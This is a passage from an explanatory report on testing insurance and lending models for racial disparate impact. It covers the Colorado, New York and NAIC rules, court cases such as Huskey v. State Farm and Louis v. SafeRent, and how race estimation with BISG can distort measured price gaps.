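2. Compare approval rates for each minority group with those for white applicants, using a logistic regression (a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes). The insurer could control for policy type, face amount, age, gender and tobacco use. If a difference had a p-value below .05, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, the insurer would check its size. A gap of 5 percentage points or more required further testing.
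3. Compare premiums per $1,000 of coverage in the same way, using a linear regression and the same controls. Further testing was required if the difference was statistically significant and the group's rate was at least 5% above the average for all policies.
4. If either gap was large enough, fit two more regressions of the approval or premium on all the variables, one without race and one with it. Compare the coefficient of each external variable in the two regressions. A coefficient measures how much the outcome changes with that variable when the others stay fixed.

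Suppose the average premium is $2.00 a year per $1,000 of coverage, or $1,000 for a $500,000 policy. The threshold would be $50 a year on that policy, or $0.10 per $1,000. A rate of $2.08 for Hispanic policyholders would end the premium test, even if the difference from white policyholders was statistically significant. A rate of $2.12 would lead to the last step if the difference was statistically significant.

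The insurer's size determines which of the two filters matters more. The following examples assume that an insurer approves about 80% of applicants, and they ignore the controls and any errors in estimating race. With 20,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants, a gap of about 1.8 percentage points is statistically significant, so the 5-point threshold decides the result. With a tenth as many applicants, the gap must reach about 5.8 points to be significant, so an insurer that small with a true gap of 5 points would pass more often than not.

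The first two comparisons did not control for health, a central reason life insurers charge more or refuse coverage. A gap caused entirely by differences in medical history could therefore trigger the last step. The regressions included medical variables only at that step. Under the draft's very strict rule, an external variable and the model that used it were "unfairly discriminatory" if the variable's coefficient differed between the two regressions, and the insurer had to take immediate steps to fix the problem.

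The draft set no minimum for this difference, so a coefficient that moved from 0.120 to 0.119 would count, as would one that rose when race was added. In real data, adding a variable to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients slightly. An insurer that reached the last step was therefore likely to fail for almost every external variable it used, including those that had contributed little to the gap. There is a separate dispute about what a larger shift would prove about a proxy.

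The draft also omitted the statute's condition about losses. Its regressions modeled the insurer's approvals and premiums, not deaths or claims, so they could not show whether an outcome was out of proportion to the risk. The test gave insurers no way to present evidence, however strong, that an external variable predicted mortality.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) found in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that errors in BIFSG's estimates of race can make a measured gap either smaller or larger than the true one.

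### The life insurers' counterproposal

In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade association, presented its own version of the test. According to Xin and colleagues, the ACLI proposal gave insurers more freedom to choose the control variables and the outcomes they tested. It also allowed BISG or other approved methods of estimating race in place of BIFSG.

The most important change was to the regression. The ACLI test would have held the output of the insurer's model fixed and looked for racial differences that remained. Suppose a model assigns each applicant a risk score that partly reconstructs race, so that Black applicants have worse scores on average and pay more. The Division's draft would compare Black and white applicants of the same age, gender and smoking status, and could find the gap. The ACLI test would compare Black and white applicants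 with the same score, and would find nothing if the insurer charged them the same price.

This approach could still detect some discrimination, such as human underwriters overriding bad scores more often for white applicants. It also makes sense if someone has already established that the score measures mortality risk fairly. But as a test for proxy variables inside the model, it assumes that most of the discrimination Colorado set out to find isn't there.

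The ACLI was right that the Division's draft was too rigid, and the independent American Academy of Actuaries (2024), a professional association, shared some of that concern. It supported giving insurers a choice of methods for estimating race, because they could run several and see how much the results varied. It suggested that the rule refer to variables that contribute "materially" to unfair discrimination, which would have avoided the problem of trivial changes in coefficients. The Academy was also unsure what "model outcome" meant in the ACLI's formula, and pointed out that it might already include the control variables. It warned that Colorado might have too few life insurance applications for statistically significant results, especially after dividing them by product and underwriting method.

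After a meeting with the ACLI and the Division that September, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed with participants who thought premiums were generally a poor outcome to test, because life insurance premiums depend on many factors outside the models. Those factors are a good reason not to attribute the whole premium gap between groups to a model, but a weaker reason to stop measuring the gap, since customers pay the premium and the statute specifically covers pricing. A regulator could measure the full gap and then work out how much of it comes from the model.

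### What Colorado requires now

Colorado has adopted rules on how insurers govern their models, but not on how they test them. The governance rule, Regulation 10-1-1, took effect for life insurers in November 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* extended it to private car insurers and health plans on October 15, 2025. The rule does not cover home insurers, so in Colorado it applies to the car premium of the couple in the previous section but not to their home premium.

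An insurer that uses external data must have its board or a board committee oversee its framework for detecting unfair discrimination. For car insurers, external data includes telematics, which are records of driving behavior collected by a device or app. The insurer must keep an inventory of its data sources and models, monitor how the models perform over time, and review the framework every year. It remains responsible for data and models it buys from vendors. Each year, an officer must sign a report of at most ten pages attesting to compliance, or the insurer must submit a plan to correct the problem.

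The rule requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination by race only, although the statute also protects sex, religion, disability and other traits. The Division dropped some stricter proposals from the final version, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). One would have required insurers to document an evaluation of their external data for bias, and another to explain clearly to consumers how external data had contributed to an adverse decision.

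The larger gap is in enforcement, because insurers must correct unfair discrimination if they detect it through "quantitative testing requirements established by the Division", but the Colorado Division of Insurance has not established any. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Division excused life insurers from describing their tests in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, and said it would expect descriptions after that. It reissued the bulletin without this deadline on June 10, 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the Division adopts testing rules for their line of business.

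Five years after the law passed, a Colorado car insurer therefore had to document who was responsible for its credit model, but did not have to report whether the model led to higher prices for Black drivers. The governance duties may still be useful, because a regulator would need an inventory of models and data sources to begin testing, but they do not establish when insurers may lawfully use a variable that tracks race.

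### New York's circular letter

New York instead gave insurers a sequence of questions to answer and left the statistics to them. The state's Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on July 11, 2024. According to *AI in Insurance Update* (Tam and Potesky, 2024), the letter covers external consumer data and artificial intelligence in both underwriting and pricing, and is not limited to one type of insurance.

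Alston & Bird (2024) describe the core of the letter as a three-step assessment that insurers must document. The insurer first checks whether its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class or on similarly situated customers. If so, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and must change the practice if it cannot find one. Even with such an explanation, it must search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs.

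This is close to the federal disparate-impact test, except that the insurer carries out every step itself, including the search for alternatives, before anyone sues. In the example, after showing that customers with all three clues cost $950, a New York insurer would also have to consider whether another variable, such as recorded mileage, could predict cost with less effect on the minority group.

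The letter does not prescribe a statistical method or a threshold. Xin and colleagues note that it does not expect insurers to collect more data on protected traits, and that insurers may infer group membership using accepted statistical methods. Leaving the method and threshold open avoids the false precision of Colorado's 2023 draft, but it also means that two insurers with the same price gap could disagree about whether the gap is disproportionate.

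New York also requires insurers to tell customers more than Colorado does. According to Debevoise & Plimpton, an insurer that charges a customer more must give details of all the information behind the decision, including its source. Colorado requires only the information a customer needs to take "meaningful action."

The circular letter is guidance, not a new statute or regulation. But Hinshaw & Culbertson's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats it as a signal of the department's enforcement priorities, so an insurer that ignored it would be taking a risk.

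### The NAIC's bulletin and examination tool

Most other states rely on the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules. In its model bulletin of December 2023, the NAIC tells insurers to test and validate their AI systems for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination. The bulletin applies only in states that adopt it. In it, the NAIC mainly reminds insurers that existing law applies to decisions they make with AI, and it includes no equivalent of New York's three steps or Colorado's numerical thresholds. For prices, the existing law is usually the cost standard, so an insurer could follow the bulletin and still conclude that an accurate proxy was lawful.

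The NAIC has since developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool to help state examiners decide which insurers need closer investigation. Bailey reports in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* that twelve states joined a pilot of the tool, including Colorado, California and Connecticut but not New York. An earlier NAIC survey found that 92% of health insurers used AI or planned to, and that nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias or discrimination. The NAIC later expanded the pilot, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. It planned to adopt the final tool in November 2026.

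The tool makes examiners more likely to ask insurers about their models, but it does not define how large a price gap is acceptable. Individual states may go further. In December 2026, Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, according to Rodriguez (2026).

### Who can see the results

If Colorado eventually requires tests, customers will probably not be able to use the results that insurers file. *Senate Bill 21-169* treats the documents the Division obtains under the law as trade secrets. They are exempt from open-records requests and subpoenas, and private plaintiffs cannot demand them in a lawsuit or introduce them as evidence. The commissioner may use them in regulatory or legal action and may publish aggregated or anonymous data.

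A reasonable argument for this secrecy is that insurers have an incentive to test as little as possible if they expect their own tests to become the main evidence against them. But secrecy makes enforcement depend on the commissioner. If the Division receives evidence of a large unexplained gap and decides not to act, the affected customers may never learn of the gap.

A plaintiff could argue that the protection does not cover the insurer's own pricing records, because its wording focuses on material in the Division's possession or control. Colorado's privilege also might not bind a federal court hearing a Fair Housing Act case about home insurance, because federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims.

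## Tying the disparity to a policy in court

A customer who sues over a price usually starts with their own bill and perhaps some public statistics. To get past the first step of the disparate-impact test, they must identify a specific policy and show that it caused a disparity between groups. How much they need depends on the stage of the case. At the start, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they make a violation plausible. If the case survives, the two sides exchange evidence in a process called discovery, and the plaintiff eventually has to prove every element. Most court rulings on algorithms come from the early stage, so they offer more guidance on what a plaintiff may allege than on what one can prove.

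### Inclusive Communities and robust causality

The leading case on causation is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Texas distributed federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. A civil-rights organization claimed that the state's method of choosing projects had increased racial segregation in Dallas, according to NLIHC's *Disparate Impact*, a summary from a housing advocacy coalition. Between 1999 and 2008, the state approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white.

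Texas's supporters argued that liability for effects alone would discourage reasonable underwriting, zoning and city planning. The Court kept the claim but limited it, by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion held that a claim relying on a statistical disparity fails if the plaintiff cannot point to a policy that caused the disparity. Kennedy called this a "robust causality requirement" and wrote that it protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create."

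The majority worried that if a disparity alone could make organizations liable, their safest course would be to make sure their numbers didn't show one. That could lead to racial quotas and raise serious constitutional questions. The Court also warned lower courts against reading the doctrine so broadly that it would inject race into every housing decision (ABA Banking Journal, 2023).

The organization later lost its own case at this step. In 2016, after the dispute returned to Texas, the trial judge ruled that the organization had challenged the state's general use of discretion rather than a specific policy, and had not proved causation.

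### Which policy, when a model sets the price

A company that prices by formula cannot easily argue that it has no policy, because it applies the same formula to every customer. When the formula has hundreds of inputs, the plaintiff can challenge a single variable, the whole model, or the decision to use the model at all.

Suppose a car insurer's Black customers pay $100 a year more on average than its white customers, and the plaintiff challenges the use of credit history. If the insurer gave everyone the same credit multiplier and changed nothing else, the gap would fall to $40. If it refitted the model without credit history, address and other variables would reproduce part of its effect, and the gap would fall only to $75. Credit history therefore accounts for $60 or $25 of the gap, depending on what the insurer would have done without it. The $25 figure seems the better measure of causation,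 since an insurer that lost a variable would normally refit its model. The plaintiff cannot calculate either figure without the insurer's data.

Challenging the whole model avoids this problem. Title VII generally requires employees to show that each particular practice they challenge causes a disparate impact, but lets them treat a decision-making process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis." The Fair Housing Act and ECOA contain no such provision. Variables that interact in a machine-learning model seem inseparable in this sense, although a defendant could reply that it can always remove one variable and refit the model. Challenging the whole model also makes it easier to defend, because an insurer may struggle to justify one questionable variable but can easily show that the model as a whole predicts claims.

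One variable can also raise a group's prices while others lower them. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let Black employees challenge a promotion test even though the employer had ultimately promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones. But failing that test eliminated a candidate from consideration, whereas a rating variable only changes the price, and other variables can offset the change. It is therefore unclear whether *Teal* would help a customer whose group paid no more overall.

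The decision to use a model is the easiest policy to allege, because the plaintiff doesn't need to know how the model works. It may be harder to prove that this decision caused the disparity, because automation did not create the gap if the company's human underwriters had produced the same one.

### Huskey v. State Farm

The best-known suit against an insurer's algorithm takes this broad approach. *Huskey v. State Farm* concerns how the company handled home insurance claims, not the premiums it charged. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz knew of no earlier insurance suit based on the effects of machine learning, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* (2025).

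Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn are Black homeowners in Illinois. In March 2022, a storm blew the roof membrane off Wynn's townhome and the three attached to it. Wynn and a white neighbor, who also had a State Farm policy, filed claims on the same day. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that Wynn's claim took about three months longer and required dozens more interactions with the company. The plaintiffs attribute such differences to software that sorts claims, partly by predicting fraud, into those State Farm can pay quickly and those that need more scrutiny.

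Their statistical evidence came from a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states.

| Experience with a claim | White respondents | Black respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Received payment within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Had to provide extra paperwork | 46% | 64% |
| Had three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% |

In its motion to dismiss, State Farm (2023) objected that the survey's cutoffs were arbitrary and that nothing indicated that it controlled for factors other than race. It also argued that the plaintiffs had not said what the algorithms were, how they were biased, or whether they had affected these two claims. These are serious objections. If Black policyholders had more complicated damage, for example, the survey could show the same gaps even if State Farm treated similar claims identically.

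In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of September 11, 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois allowed the case against State Farm to continue. It held that the plaintiffs needed only a plausible disparity. The court accepted State Farm's decision to automate claims processing with algorithmic tools as a specific policy, and did not require more precision at that stage.

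The plaintiffs based the causal link on general allegations about machine learning. They argued that antifraud tools are especially prone to bias because a company can find fraud only in the claims it investigates. If a tool sends investigators more claims from Black policyholders, they will find more fraud in that group, which will appear to justify still more scrutiny. The court found it plausible that something similar had happened at State Farm. The inference was generous, since the plaintiffs had no direct evidence of how State Farm's tools worked.

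The court let only part of the suit proceed. It allowed the claim under the Fair Housing Act's ban on discrimination in services connected with a dwelling, reasoning that home insurance remains such a service after the owner moves in. It dismissed a claim that State Farm had made the homes "unavailable", because neither plaintiff had adequately alleged that the company's conduct forced her out. It also dismissed a claim under the section on home loans and other financial assistance, because the 1992 *American Family* decision held that insurers do not provide such assistance. Huskey could not seek an injunction because she was no longer a customer.

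State Farm also invoked the McCarran-Ferguson Act. The court rejected this defense because the company had not identified any Illinois law that required or condoned claims handling with racially disparate effects, but said State Farm could raise it again if the case came to depend on whether its practices were actuarially sound.

A challenge to premiums would probably reach that problem much sooner. The Illinois court acknowledged that McCarran-Ferguson might stop it from calculating the relative value of policies. In *PCI v HUD*, a later case about HUD's rule, Pallmeyer (2024) cited *Huskey* when listing claims processing among the parts of insurance that, unlike setting premiums by risk, do not involve actuarial decisions. *Huskey* therefore helps a pricing plaintiff mainly as a precedent on how much detail about an algorithm a complaint needs.

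No court has decided whether State Farm's tools caused the disparities, and the company denies the allegations. Discovery was ongoing in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. Romero (2025) reports in *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination* that policyholders in Alabama made similar allegations about State Farm's claims algorithms in a later suit.

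### When a vendor owns the model

State Farm dealt directly with the customers, but the plaintiffs in *Louis v. SafeRent* also sued the firm that supplied the score. SafeRent sold landlords a tenant-screening score between 200 and 800, based on credit history, evictions and other records. Mary Louis, a Black woman whose housing voucher paid about 69% of her rent, was turned down for an apartment because of her score. When she offered references from landlords and employers, the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result.

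SafeRent Solutions (2022) argued that landlords were responsible for the housing decisions. Landlords did choose the minimum score, but according to the allegations in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), they did not know how SafeRent weighted the factors and could not change the algorithm. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) filed a statement supporting the plaintiffs' view that the Fair Housing Act covers screening companies. The court agreed and allowed the disparate-impact claims against both SafeRent and the management company to proceed.

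SafeRent then settled for up to $2.275 million, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. For at least five years, the company may not use its score to recommend approving or declining applicants with vouchers unless civil-rights experts have validated the model. The court gave the settlement final approval in November 2024 but never decided whether the score had caused a racial disparity or whether SafeRent could justify it. The case also concerned access to apartments, not the rent charged for them.

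A plaintiff who survives dismissal can still lose at trial. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), decided six days before the Massachusetts ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut ruled for the same company, under its former name, on Fair Housing Act claims about its screening of criminal records.

Vendor liability is also developing in employment law. Wiessner (2026), in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, reports that Workday must face claims that its software unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies. The *SafeRent* reasoning would be most useful against the supplier of a rent-setting program, because the Fair Housing Act does not limit its ban to landlords. ECOA applies to creditors, so a firm that only sells scores to car lenders may fall outside it.

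### A single variable in a student-loan model

The Massachusetts settlement described earlier is an example of a narrower claim. In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and test its AI underwriting models. Earnest's model had assessed applicants using the cohort default rate, which is the average default rate among borrowers who attended a particular school. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that using this rate led to worse approval rates and loan terms for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants.

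The state could therefore identify a specific variable and explain how it could have produced the disparity. Two applicants with the same income and payment record could receive different results because other people from their schools had repaid at different rates. The case is closer to a pricing dispute than *Huskey* or *SafeRent* is, because the allegations covered loan terms as well as approvals. The case settled, so no court decided whether the variable had caused the disparity or whether its ability to predict default would have justified its use.

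The attorney general also had an advantage that Huskey, Wynn and Louis lacked: the power to demand information from a company before suing it.

### Did the company create the disparity?

Defendants' more basic objection to all these claims is that when a company applies one formula to everyone, the disparity comes from existing inequality. The plaintiffs in *SafeRent* cited median credit scores from October 2021 of 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers. A landlord or insurer that uses credit history did not create those differences. Defendants argue that a correlation between race and a variable does not prove that the company caused the disparity.

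The federal appeals court that covers Texas accepted a version of this argument in *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property Co.* (2019). The same organization that had sued Texas challenged Dallas-area landlords who refused to rent to voucher holders, most of whom were Black. The majority upheld the dismissal, objecting that the organization had not shown the area's racial composition before the landlords adopted their policy or how it changed afterward. Huskey and Wynn might have failed under this approach, because their survey included no data from before State Farm automated its claims.

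The reply begins with *Griggs*, in which Duke Power lost even though it had not created the gap in schooling. An insurer that uses credit history turns a gap in credit scores into a gap in premiums, much as Duke Power's diploma rule turned a gap in schooling into unequal access to jobs.

Another federal appeals court adopted similar reasoning in *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018). A mobile home park in Virginia required all adult residents to prove they were in the country legally. Virginia statistics indicated that Latinos were ten times as likely as others to be unable to do so. The majority held that this disparity could satisfy the robust causality requirement. A dissenting judge objected that the park had not caused Latinos to make up most of the undocumented population.

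The plaintiffs' reply is more faithful to *Griggs*, which the Supreme Court relied on in *Inclusive Communities*. If a policy had to make conditions worse than before, Duke Power could have defended its diploma rule for the better departments by pointing out that it dated from 1955. But the defendants have identified a difficulty for pricing. Many variables that predict cost also correlate with race, so a large insurer could fail the first step for many of them. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on whether it could justify each one.

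A more useful approach is to ask what would happen to the gap if the company dropped or changed the policy. The court then does not have to decide who created the underlying inequality. In the earlier example, the gap fell from $100 to $75 when the insurer refitted its model without credit history, so using credit history caused $25 of the gap. If the gap had stayed at $100, the claim against that variable should fail, even if credit scores correlated strongly with race.

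### Getting access to the model

This calculation requires the model and the data, and *Huskey* shows that getting either can take a long time. The plaintiffs said State Farm kept most details of its claims process confidential, saying that disclosure would undermine its efforts against fraud. They inferred which tools it used from marketing material, securities filings and a patent application.

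At a hearing in February 2024, five months after the case survived dismissal, neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the tools existed, and State Farm "did not seem entirely sure," according to the order that followed. The judge found the plaintiffs' request for information too broad. State Farm's proposal was too narrow, because limiting discovery to machine learning and artificial intelligence might have left out other algorithms that sorted claims. The plaintiffs would need class-wide claims data and statistics to replace their survey with a proper analysis, but the judge postponed the exchange of those records to a second phase and told the parties to identify the tools first.

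Outside suppliers made the search harder. The plaintiffs subpoenaed seven companies, including Salesforce, Duck Creek and Verisk, but in April 2024 the court suspended the subpoenas while it considered State Farm's request for a protective order. In January 2025 the court granted that request and denied most of the plaintiffs' motion to force further disclosure (*Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025). The protective order was "without prejudice," so the plaintiffs could try again later.

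Proceeding in stages is defensible, because a company should not have to hand over years of records about tools it may never have used. But the plaintiff needs evidence from inside the company to prove causation, and each stage adds months or years to the case.

Trade secrecy does not always prevent disclosure. In a dispute over a health insurer's use of the nH Predict model, a federal court held that the plaintiffs were entitled to documents about how the model worked and why the company had developed it, according to the National Law Review. *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits* (Rabb, 2026) reports that the Alabama Supreme Court has also required State Farm to disclose claims-handling trade secrets under court review. The nH Predict case did not concern discrimination, but judges in a disparate-impact suit could use similar arrangements, such as letting only the lawyers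 and their experts see the documents.

The cost of experts makes it hard to bring such a case for one customer, so plaintiffs usually need to represent a class. Huskey and Wynn want to represent Black policyholders in six states who had to provide extra paperwork, had three or more interactions with staff, or waited more than a month. That class would include 134 of the 151 Black people in their survey. But many white policyholders had the same experiences. Among respondents, 70% of Black and 61% of white policyholders did not receive payment within a month. Even if State Farm's tools caused that entire gap, most of the Black policyholders who waited would have waited anyway, and no one can tell from the survey which ones would not have.

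Courts may refuse to certify a class when its members' losses need individual proof. In April 2026, a federal appeals court voted 10–7 to decertify a class of owners of 90,000 totaled cars. It held that a simple estimate of each owner's loss would deny State Farm the right to show it had paid individual owners fairly, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026). The decision does not bind the Illinois court. Huskey and Wynn have also asked for an injunction and to proceed as a class on particular issues, which could avoid some calculations of individual losses.

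Pricing plaintiffs may find this requirement easier to meet. Once they have the model, an expert can recalculate every customer's price without the disputed variable and show who overpaid and by how much. Plaintiffs may still be unable to sue as a group, because many credit card and personal loan contracts require customers to bring their claims individually in private arbitration.

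## Estimating protected class when it was never recorded

A plaintiff who obtains a company's model and every customer's price still cannot calculate a racial price gap without knowing each customer's race. Most companies have no record of it, so regulators and researchers usually estimate it from names and addresses. Errors in these estimates can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is.

### Why most companies have no record

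Mortgage lenders are the main exception. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires them to collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity, so regulators can compare mortgage rates by race directly. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about race, color, religion, national origin or sex (CFPB, *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, 2014).

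The prohibition makes it harder for a lender to treat applicants differently because of race, but it also stops the lender from checking whether its prices have a disparate impact.

Regulation B does not cover insurance, but insurers generally do not ask customers about their protected class either. Xin and colleagues point to legal restrictions, customers' reluctance, and concern about how companies would use the answers. A record of customers' race would also help a plaintiff with the first step of a disparate-impact claim, which gives insurers another reason not to ask.

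Privacy law is another obstacle, mainly for retailers. Colorado and Virginia, for example, treat racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data and generally require a customer's consent to process it. Both states exempt most banks and insurers, which are covered by a separate federal privacy law. European rules on sensitive data are stricter.

### From a surname and an address to a probability

The usual method in the United States is BISG, short for Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Health researchers developed it to study disparities in care, and the CFPB later adopted it for loans. It starts with a census list that gives the racial and ethnic makeup of the people with each surname, then updates that information using the customer's address:

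> P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ (P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′))

Here r is a group, s is a surname and g is an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. The denominator adds up this product over all groups, so the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose there are two groups, and 45% of people with a customer's surname belong to the first and 55% to the second. The customer's area is home to 0.04% of the first group's national population and 0.01% of the second's. Multiplying .45 by .0004 gives .00018, and multiplying .55 by .0001 gives .000055. The first product is about 77% of the total, so the customer has an estimated 77% chance of belonging to the first group, up from 45% based on the surname alone.

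The formula uses the share of each group's national population that lives in the area, not the group's share of the area's residents. The surname percentages already reflect each group's national size, so using the group's share of the area's residents would count group size twice.

BIFSG, the version in Colorado's 2023 draft test, also multiplies each product by how common the customer's first name is within the group. If that name is twice as common in the first group as in the second, the 77% becomes 87%.

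BISG assumes that, within a racial group, surname and place of residence are independent. In the CFPB's example, this would fail if Black people named Jones favored a certain neighborhood more than Black people in general and more than Joneses in general. Relatives who share a name often live near each other, which also breaks the assumption. Broad categories are another problem, because Vietnamese and Indian Americans, for example, both count as Asian but have different surnames and often live in different places.

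BISG also relies on data about the general population, which may differ from a company's customers. When the CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications with reported race, it estimated that 7.5% of applicants were Black, while the actual figure was 6.2%. *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), a study for the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' trade group, found a larger error in another set of mortgage applications, where the estimate was 11.0% and the actual figure was 7.8%. Black adults are less likely than white adults to apply for a mortgage, and BISG does not account for this. If members of the first group in the example were half as likely as others to become customers, the correct probability would be 62%, not 77%.

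Even so, BISG is good at ranking people by how likely they are to belong to a group. If one picks a Black applicant and a non-Black applicant at random from the CFPB's sample, the Black applicant has the higher estimated probability of being Black about 95% of the time. BISG performs much worse for American Indian and multiracial applicants. For each group, the correlation between the estimated probability and reported identity was about 0.05.

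### How wrong labels change a price gap

Suppose members of the first group pay $500 on average and everyone else pays $400, so the true gap is $100. An auditor uses BISG to divide the customers into two estimated groups. Actual members make up 75% of the estimated first group and 10% of the estimated second group. If the mislabeled customers pay the same on average as others in their true group, the estimated first group averages $475 and the second $410, so the auditor would report a gap of $65.

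Xin and colleagues found the same effect in data from North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race. They took 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes who had driver's licenses and matched each to the average monthly car insurance quote for someone of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Every quote was for a standard customer with a clean record, good credit, minimum coverage and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then used BIFSG to label each voter with the most probable group. About 74% of the voters labeled Black and 11% of those labeled white had reported being Black, so the errors were close to those in the example.

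To isolate the effect of wrong labels, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported racial group. The gap between Black and white drivers fell from $2.66 a month with reported race to $1.71 with estimated race. White drivers had the lowest premiums and were the largest group, so those mislabeled as Black lowered the average premium for drivers labeled Black.

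But when the researchers used the actual quotes, the estimated gap was $3.42, 29% larger than the true one. It remained too large after they controlled for age and sex, and after they added local income, poverty and unemployment. The estimated gaps for Hispanic and Asian drivers were slightly too small before these adjustments.

A gap can grow in this way when the labeling errors follow neighborhood boundaries. BIFSG tends to give people the label of the group that predominates locally. The estimated gap widens when it labels a white driver "Black" because he lives in a mostly Black ZIP code, where he also faces a higher premium. It also widens when it labels a Black driver in a cheaper, mostly white ZIP code "white."

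The next table adds this pattern to the $100 example. The true averages are still $500 and $400, and the labels are as accurate as before.

| | Labeled first group | Labeled second group |
|---|---|---|
| Actual members | 300 customers, average $530 | 100 customers, average $410 |
| Non-members | 100 customers, average $490 | 900 customers, average $390 |

The customers labeled as the first group now pay an average of $520 and the others $392, so the auditor would report a gap of $128. To tell whether the estimated gap is too large or too small, the auditor therefore needs to know both how often the labels are wrong and what the mislabeled customers pay.

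The North Carolina quotes vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, so location has far more influence on them than it does in a real tariff that also uses driving records and credit history. The study is good evidence that using estimated race can exaggerate a gap, but it is a poor guide to how large the exaggeration would be at a particular insurer.

### Cutoffs, weights and ranges

Some auditors assign customers to a group only if their estimated probability of belonging to it passes a cutoff, such as 80%, which leaves out many people. In the CFPB's mortgage sample, an 80% cutoff classified 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, while 11,073 had reported being Hispanic.

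The cutoff also changes which members of a group the auditor counts. Baines and Courchane found that an 80% cutoff missed 98% of Black applicants in census tracts that were less than 10% Black, and that it missed more Black and Hispanic applicants as incomes and credit scores rose. The people it identified therefore had lower incomes and credit scores than the group as a whole. If a lender charges more for weak credit, comparing the prices these people pay with the prices white borrowers pay is likely to exaggerate the gap.

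Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when cutoffs produce estimates that are too high or too low. The direction depends on how far outcomes differ between groups on the same side of the cutoff, and between members of the same group on opposite sides of it. They also found that estimates can change a great deal with the choice of cutoff, which is arbitrary. Among Baines and Courchane's applicants, a 50% cutoff identified 48% of Black applicants, but 44% of the people it labeled Black were not. Raising the cutoff to 80% reduced the share of wrong labels to 22% but identified only 24% of Black applicants.

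Weighting customers by their estimated probability of belonging to the protected group avoids the need for a cutoff. A customer with a 77% probability counts as 0.77 of a person in the average for members and 0.23 of a person in the average for non-members. But all customers with the same surname and address area get the same weights, so this method cannot detect a price difference between members and non-members among them. If members pay more than non-members with the same surname and address area, weighting understates the gap.

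Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, showed that names and addresses are generally not enough to determine the price gap between groups. Suppose 100 customers share a surname and an area, and each has a 50% chance of belonging to a protected group. Half pay $600 and half pay $400. The group's members could be the 50 who pay $600, the 50 who pay $400, or any mixture. The gap could therefore be anywhere from $200 against the group to $200 in its favor, and a larger sample with the same percentages would not narrow that range.

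Kallus and colleagues' method finds the narrowest range of price gaps consistent with the data. The range shrinks when names and addresses predict either race or price more precisely. For a plaintiff, a range of $40 to $130 would be strong evidence, because the group pays more even at the lower end. A range of –$20 to $150 would leave open whether there was any gap, even if a BISG analysis of the same data produced a single, precise-looking figure.

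### The Ally Bank case

Ally, one of the largest car finance companies in the United States, bought loans from more than 12,000 dealers. Its pricing model set a "buy rate," normally the lowest interest rate at which Ally would accept a loan. The dealer could then charge the customer up to 2.5 percentage points more, or up to 2 points more on longer loans and loans to the riskiest borrowers. Ally paid the dealer from the extra interest. The CFPB and the Justice Department objected to this markup, not to the model's buy rate.

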